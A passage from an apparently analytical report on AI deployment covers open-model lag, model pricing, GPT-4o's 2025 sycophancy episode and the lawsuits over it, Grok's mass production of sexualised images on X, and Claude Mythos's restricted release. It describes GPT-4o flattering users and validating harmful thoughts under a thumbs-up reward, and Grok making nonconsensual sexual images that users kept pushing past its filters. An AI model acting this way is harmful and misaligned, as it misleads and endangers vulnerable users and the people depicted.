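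Limiting the data to Plus makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the great majority of users, who don't pay. It also leaves out the heaviest users, on the Pro plan and the API, so OpenAI considers its estimate conservative. The selection matters most when comparing countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average reasoning use, but $20 a month is a lot there, and OpenAI acknowledges that people who pay it may be unusually intensive users.

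OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the report, which promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments education, health and cybersecurity projects built on the company's products. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the programme, announced the findings. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warned that some countries risked falling behind in ways that would be hard to reverse, and recommended his own programme as the remedy.

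Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, explains shallow use as a problem with the product. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that if people open ChatGPT a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives. Talk of a capability gap looks to him like a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly fit what people want. OpenAI started testing advertising in February 2026, and Evans thinks the ads are partly meant to pay for giving free users the best models, in the hope that they will then use ChatGPT more.

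The router experiment gives each side of this disagreement some support. Use of reasoning among free users rose at least sevenfold when OpenAI stopped making them choose a model, so ignorance and awkward menus accounted for some of the gap. But nobody has shown that those users valued the slower answers, and OpenAI's later changes suggest that many did not. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, offered better support for the company's view in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*, people send 50% more messages a day after six months and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work. People who found no use for it had presumably left by then, which would raise both numbers. Evans is probably right about many casual users, but the overhang is real for people whose work includes the tasks these models do well.

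Users also can't easily see what they are missing. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled very simple questions while its top paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Willison (2026), who quotes him, adds that the voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, though people expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

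### How soon open models catch up

The spread from o1 to R1 took four months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found the same average lag for the first five months of 2026. They measured the lag on each day by taking the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch index and counting back to the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better.

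"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because uncertain scores make it easier for an open model to count as caught up. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from the previous August but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November, so by the stricter rule it was at least five months behind. Edwards and Emberson also warn that leading companies keep some of their best models private, which makes the measured gap too small.

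Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides what the models are good at. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow computer security tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

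| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

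The rows measure different things, so they don't show that the gap is widening. AISI found a narrower security gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier models.

These lags put a rough limit on the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Hardware requirements add only a little to the delay. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

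### What a fixed capability costs

To compare price falls over different periods, one can convert them to a yearly rate:

yearly fall = (old price ÷ new price)^(12 ÷ months between them)

The price of a model at GPT-3.5's level on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. The four-month drop from o1's price to R1's would come to about 20,000-fold a year, an absurd rate, so one pair of prices is poor evidence of a trend. Prices per token also understate what reasoning costs, because a reasoning model uses many more tokens per question.

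The price of the best available access, however, has risen. OpenAI's most expensive personal subscription cost $20 a month in 2023, $200 from December 2024 and $500 from September 2026. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October 2026, free users got a version called Luna, Plus subscribers got Sol, and the highest reasoning setting used Astra.

Cheap copies matter more once the copied ability is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help ordinary people make biological weapons, and Adler asked what would happen when a freely downloadable model could do the same. Two months later Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.8 on the Epoch AI index, against 143.4 for Opus 4. The index does not test weapons knowledge, so the two models may have differed greatly in that area. The evidence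 on hacking is more direct. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

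## GPT-4o: failures found in mass use

For more than a year, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI kept retraining it, largely to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The April 2025 update did not greatly change what the model could do and gave nobody new access, so it is a good case for seeing what a company can learn just from having hundreds of millions of users.

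### Three days of flattery

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised people lavishly. A week later, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear, even when it is false or harmful.

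Users complained in public and posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating going hungry, which ChatGPT wrote. By 30 April, Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had not published the weights.

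### A reward for being liked

OpenAI trains its chat models first on examples of ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that it weighs against each other. In simplified form, a response earns

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is a score for one quality, such as correctness or safety, and each w is the weight that OpenAI gives it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

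A small weight on a thumbs-up signal can change which response scores highest. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan (the numbers here are invented). An honest critique scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The critique wins on the main signal alone, but if thumbs-up gets 30% of the weight, the critique scores 0.68 and the flattering reply 0.69, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

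OpenAI believes something like this happened when the update weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so they are the most likely cause but unproven.

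### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality looked generally good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and nobody had measurements to support this impression. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

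The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage. The update had trained the model to maximise one of these measures, so a much larger test would have given a more precise but equally misleading result.

OpenAI probably did not need 500 million weekly users to find this fault. The flattery was common enough for a few testers to sense it, and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks included no test for it. After launch, members of the public judged the replies by reading them and could embarrass the company if it did nothing. A dedicated test and more respect for the testers' doubts might have led OpenAI to find and address the fault before launch.

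OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release checks and said that behaviour problems, including problems with personality, deception and reliability, could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

One lesson did depend on public use, because no test of the model could have shown what people were using it for. OpenAI said it had come to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before.

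### Counting people in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The table converts the shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people | Share of messages |
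|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people are counted in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the guides, and searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially.

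Rare conditions are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 for psychosis would produce false alarms for 0.1% of users, more than the 0.07% in the table. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it did not publish the error rate.

The figures also count people who may be in distress, whatever the cause. They don't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, how many it helped, or how many would have been just as ill without it. To learn that, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

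### How many users it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure affects each user with probability p, and users are independent of each other, the chance that it occurs at least once among n users is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p.

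Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users, so a developer needs roughly 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such person. But a failure also requires a bad response. If one in a hundred of these people (an invented figure) got a response that made things worse, the failure rate would be 0.0007%, and the developer would need about 430,000 users to have a 95% chance of at least one failure.

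| Users observed for a week | Chance of at least one case at 0.07% | Chance of at least one case at 0.0007% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 13% |
| 430,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

At the lower rate, a trial with 20,000 people would most likely find nothing, while 800 million users would produce about 5,600 cases every week. The best argument for learning from wide access is that some failures are too rare for an ordinary-sized trial to find but still hurt thousands of people once a product is popular.

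However, the formula overstates how well a trial can detect failures. It assumes that the people in the trial resemble the eventual public, which GPT-3's customers did not. The value of p may be many times higher for a lonely teenager at night than for a programmer at work. The formula also leaves out time. A dependence that develops over three months can't show up in a one-week trial, however many people take part.

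Someone also has to notice a case and trace it to the model. If q is the chance that both happen, the developer needs about 3/(pq) users. If only one case in a hundred is noticed and traced, the number of users needed rises from 430,000 to 43 million.

Some failures have a p of exactly zero until a more capable model arrives, and until then the formula gives zero for any number of users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that their complaints cite, among much else, "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes. People who chatted with GPT-4o in 2025 could not have exposed that problem, because the chatbot did not carry out long tasks on its own.

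### Harm that took longer to surface

The flattery came to light within days because a single reply was enough to show it, and anyone could post a screenshot. Emotional dependence is harder to detect because it grows over months of private conversation. The user is best placed to notice it but may be the least able to recognize it.

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents sued OpenAI in August, about 15 months after GPT-4o was added to ChatGPT. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), call it the first wrongful-death case against the company. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If the allegation is right, the problem was already dangerous before the update, and the rollback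 removed only its extreme form.

Seven more plaintiffs sued in November, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), they claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because makers of products face strict liability for defects. OpenAI argues that it provides a service. The families answer that the company's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these choices are defects.

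The states' lawsuits cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and keep them engaged. OpenAI describes the April 2025 update as a training mistake that it reversed within days. That account fits poorly with a deliberate plan for that update, but it doesn't address the broader complaint about how GPT-4o behaved in the months before.

Lawsuits are a slow and selective way to find failures. They reveal cases in which a family has the chat records and a lawyer. A court then has to decide the cause, and the two sides will dispute whether the chatbot made a despairing person worse or the person turned to it because of the despair. But lawsuits have produced detailed histories of long conversations, which thumbs-up buttons and a week's traffic could not have supplied.

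### The model people wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that users protested and that some had grown attached to the old model. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Some had told the company that they needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

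OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since only paying users had the option and most ChatGPT users don't pay. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and programmers could still use it through the API for the time being.

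An access step can thus be hard to undo even when the developer has full control of the model. Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 could turn to other tools, but some GPT-4o users valued the manner of that particular model, so a substitute was no use to them. OpenAI also learned two conflicting lessons from its users. The April episode taught it to distrust the pleasure people take in an agreeable chatbot, yet it said the August protest directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with more warmth and more control over tone. A chatbot can be warm without flattering people, but the two are easy to confuse when the evidence is that users like it.

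### Whether later models did better

GPT-5 came out more than three months after the April episode, so OpenAI had time to apply what it had learned. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default GPT-5 model of 15 August with an update released on 3 October, which OpenAI prepared with help from more than 170 clinicians. Two of the tests in the comparison were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August model retrospectively.

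| Responses that did not break OpenAI's rules | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent (existing test) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions (existing test) | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August model did fairly well on the dangers OpenAI was already testing for and badly on the ones it wasn't. This is partly because OpenAI assembled the tests from cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. Still, the lessons of mass use do not seem to have improved GPT-5 by themselves. The improvement came after OpenAI had turned them into definitions, training examples and a test.

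Clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement than automated grading did. With automated grading, the share of failures on the new mental health test fell by about nine-tenths between August and October. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the October model. The two comparisons use different older models and different conversations, and clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the 39% deserves more weight as a measure of how much safer the chatbot became.

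Independent testers also found progress. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website for 20 turns per conversation and graded the replies. GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting both strength and frequency. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back. The threefold difference is rough, because each version had only 14 conversations and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

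The same study casts doubt on much other testing. Researchers usually test models through the API, but GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly there as on the website. Through the API, the August version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by early October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update may have caused the change. Whatever the cause, a safety result that identifies a model only by name can be out of date within two months.

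There is little sign that sycophancy is declining across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini at 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, where a higher number means more sycophancy, so the third generation was about as sycophantic as the first.

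One reason may be that sycophancy has several sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training and found some kinds already present in models that had only learned to predict text. Models validated users much more after developers trained them on example responses, a stage that comes before they are rewarded for responses people like. A company that fixes its thumbs-up signal, as OpenAI did, has dealt with one source and may carry the others into its next model.

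Overcorrecting for sycophancy can also make models too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic by default but rarely cold. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made some fail more often by being cold. That failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra, from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

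The evidence that some flattery remains is stronger than the evidence on how much it matters. Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions about investments, charitable giving, public policy and similar topics, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Yet people who consulted it ended up less extreme, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, that benefit shrank, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. These results are reassuring about ordinary advice, but they provide little evidence about someone in a mental health crisis who talks to a chatbot every night for months. OpenAI's own estimates suggest that such people are too rare for an experiment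 of 1,500 to include more than one or two.

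## Grok's image editing on X: an old ability placed in front of millions

Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X used Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. One estimate puts the total at about 3 million in eleven days. Journalists had reported the problem months before mass use began, whereas OpenAI learned of some of GPT-4o's failures only through mass use. Software had been able to make such pictures for years.

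### An industry that already existed

Pornographic *deepfakes*, realistic fake images or videos of real people, appeared in the late 2010s. One of the biggest websites for them had 12 million monthly users by November 2023. People who couldn't make the images themselves could ask someone else to, as on the web forum studied in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), where some users provided deepfakes for others.

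Apps and websites known as *nudifiers* then removed the need for skill. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* notes that users needed only an internet connection and a single photo, and that ten of the leading sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Visits to one of them had more than doubled since the first half of the year. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the business was worth up to $36 million a year.

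People could also make these images with open-weight image models. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing such models, banned content depicting real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind these images, cites a 404 Media report that called the ban a major blow to the people making the images.

The same paper cites another 404 Media report from that month, which showed that Grok would already undress women in public replies on X. So even on X, the ability was at least seven months old when the surge began.

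### What changed on X

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. People could publicly ask Grok to change a picture someone had posted, and Grok would post the result as a reply.

Placement changed more than any other part of access. Nudifiers weren't hard to find. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that examined ten of them, found that a simple search brought up pages reviewing and promoting such sites. But a person still had to look for one, while Grok was already on a network that people opened every day, next to the photographs posted there.

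Price mattered too, because the sites Offlimits examined gave away a few images and then sold credits, whereas Grok's feature was at first open to users who didn't pay. Skill mattered less, because the nudifiers had already made it unnecessary.

Distribution was the one barrier that specialist tools had not removed. Someone who made a fake on a nudifier site still had to send or post it to humiliate the victim. Grok posted the image itself, often where the victim and her followers would see it, and each reply showed other users what they could ask for. Musk joined in at first, reposting generated images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Public replies probably helped the practice spread by giving people ideas, as screenshots had done for ChatGPT. That would also explain why people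 used the ability far less between May and December.

### Three million images, give or take

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It sorted them with the help of AI and scaled up the result:

estimated total = all images × (sexualised images in the sample ÷ sample size)

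The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3.0 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so its range is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for misclassified images, and age is hard to judge from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding because 23,000 is the central estimate, not the minimum, and an image that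 CCDH classed as sexualised may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

The larger gap is that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out, so the 3 million includes any pictures that people made of themselves. A count of sexualised images can also miss real violations. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI deepfake boom is outpacing Europe's safeguards* reports that a British sex worker felt sick when she found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity, although she was used to posting revealing photos of her own.

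A separate *New York Times* analysis makes the order of magnitude believable. It also used AI to sort the images, with people checking a selection. Its figure was at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million in eleven days, or about 180,000 a day.

At the same pace, Grok would have made about 8 million such images in a month, while ten nudifier sites drew 10 million monthly visits. This isn't enough to conclude that Grok produced more such images than the whole nudifier industry, because a visit may yield several images or none. Many of Grok's images also showed people in bikinis or transparent clothing, while the specialist sites sell nudes. Still, one feature operating publicly on one network had approached the scale of an industry that had been growing for years.

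### X's answer, and the governments'

X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, its safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported that Musk complained that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship".

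X's argument has some force, since every image began with a person's request, and Britain has since made the request itself a crime. But X did more than host other people's uploads, because Grok made each picture and posted it under its own name. And a few rule-breakers can't be the whole explanation when about two-thirds of the tool's output was sexualised.

The company then restricted the feature twice. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying users. nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it an "insult" that Grok would still do this for anyone willing to pay. On 14 January X added technical barriers, banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal.

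Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three had restored access by early February.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with one another and what they find through search, so it applied to images that Grok posted on X. Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The same picture from the same model could therefore fall inside or outside the act depending on where the model had been placed. On 3 February, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into both the development and deployment of Grok.

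The European Commission had asked X for information about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot produced antisemitic posts. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One question in the announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions.

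The table shows where the main legal measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation of X | 12 January 2026 | Open, with no provisional finding announced |
| European Commission's investigation of X | 26 January 2026 | Undecided |
| British offence of creating or requesting such images of adults without consent | 6 February 2026 | In force |
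| EU ban on AI systems that make them | 2 December 2026 | In force, with most leading nudifier sites still reachable |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography that was unrelated to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

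The EU's "nudifier ban" applies to general chatbots as well as specialist apps. It prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or any child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Whether the restrictions worked

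No published count shows how much the paywall achieved. CCDH's sample ends on 8 January, the day before X introduced the paywall, and the images the *Times* analysed date from the first week of the month. The paywall must have excluded many casual users, and it may have deterred others because subscribers leave payment details. Five days after introducing it, X decided it needed stronger measures.

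The limits of 14 January were more serious, and Ofcom called them a "welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. They were still incomplete, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone app reportedly went on undressing real people. 404 Media reported the same month on a Telegram channel whose members kept finding ways around Grok's safeguards. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects investigations of such crimes, cites a later WIRED report that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The most reasonable inference from these scattered reports is that the flood of public replies shrank a great deal while determined users carried on.

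The national blocks are also hard to judge. Italians quickly looked for ways around the ChatGPT block in 2023, and Malaysia's block could not stop someone in another country from altering a Malaysian woman's photograph.

On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten leading specialist sites were still online, and only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that together they had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The total is nearly four times Indicator's figure for October 2025, but the two lists of sites differ, so the rise may be much smaller. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, likewise found most of the biggest sites accessible in at least two EU countries. A first-day check is little guide to what enforcement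 will achieve, but it does show that the older market was still active after the year of outrage over Grok.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. The researchers found live manipulated images of only eight of the 50. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudifier beside their portrait or biography, and for many of the rest the researchers found only traces in search results.

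Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that the strictest platform rules don't cover. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but a victim often has to find the image first. Shultz and colleagues would rather put duties on search engines, app stores, payment firms and hosting companies. This approach has some precedent, as the deepfake site with 12 million users closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on stopped serving it.

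### A lesson that was already available

The basic harm can hardly have been new to xAI. The press report on Grok had appeared in May 2025, and in October Italy's data protection authority barred Clothoff, a leading nudifier, from processing Italians' data because of the risks to the people depicted, especially minors. MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) covered the order nearly three months before X introduced its feature.

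Remedies were also available. A lawsuit cited by Vergnolle alleges that xAI had failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". The better evidence is that X put technical limits in place 16 days after the feature appeared, which it could hardly have done if they had required new research.

A small trial would have exposed the problem too. By the rule used earlier for rare failures, a tester needs about 3/p cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. Sexualised images of apparent children made up 0.5% of CCDH's sample, so about 600 random images would have been enough. That share was measured at the height of a craze, and early testers would presumably have made fewer such requests. But even if the true rate had been a tenth as high, 6,000 images would have been enough, and Grok was making that many every 20 minutes or so.

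X seems not to have assessed Grok's risks. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". Internal documents reported by the *Washington Post* suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence of motive is weaker than the evidence of neglect, though the company did advertise a "spicy" mode for its video generator.

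xAI did gain some information that only a public release could provide, such as which evasions people try once a filter is in place. That is useful for the next filter. It is a poor return on millions of images, and a company could have collected much of it by paying testers to attack the feature before launch.

Governments learned somewhat more, mostly about gaps in their own rules. Ofcom had to explain publicly that its powers did not cover part of Grok. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who handled the EU ban, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers had seen a gap in how the law dealt with deepfakes. In Britain the episode mainly sped up measures that were already under way. Parliament had passed the offence of creating such images in June 2025, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. A ban on nudification apps was already expected when Kendall confirmed in January that it would go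 into a bill before Parliament.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe lacked an applicable law. In Vergnolle's analysis, Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, so X already had a duty to assess and reduce the risks. If the Commission agrees, platforms will have to do this before they give users access to a model. The Commission had not decided by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening the case.

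## Claude Mythos: a large capability step with access held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave it only to about 50 organisations, and asked them to repair important software before attackers got a similar model. Mythos was a sharp improvement on earlier models that almost nobody could use, whereas ChatGPT had given the public an ability that programmers could already buy. Giving a model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users is known as *managed access*.

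### The gain over Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and the programme for sharing it. Anthropic said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting *vulnerabilities*, flaws that let an attacker crash a system, take it over or steal data. The company attributed this to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning.

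Within a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have since fixed both.

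Outside testers also saw a large gain, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Britain's AISI reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Mythos also came first on two new academic benchmarks, though Anthropic had supported their development.

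### Who got access

The launch partners were eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. They could all use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in *open-source* software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

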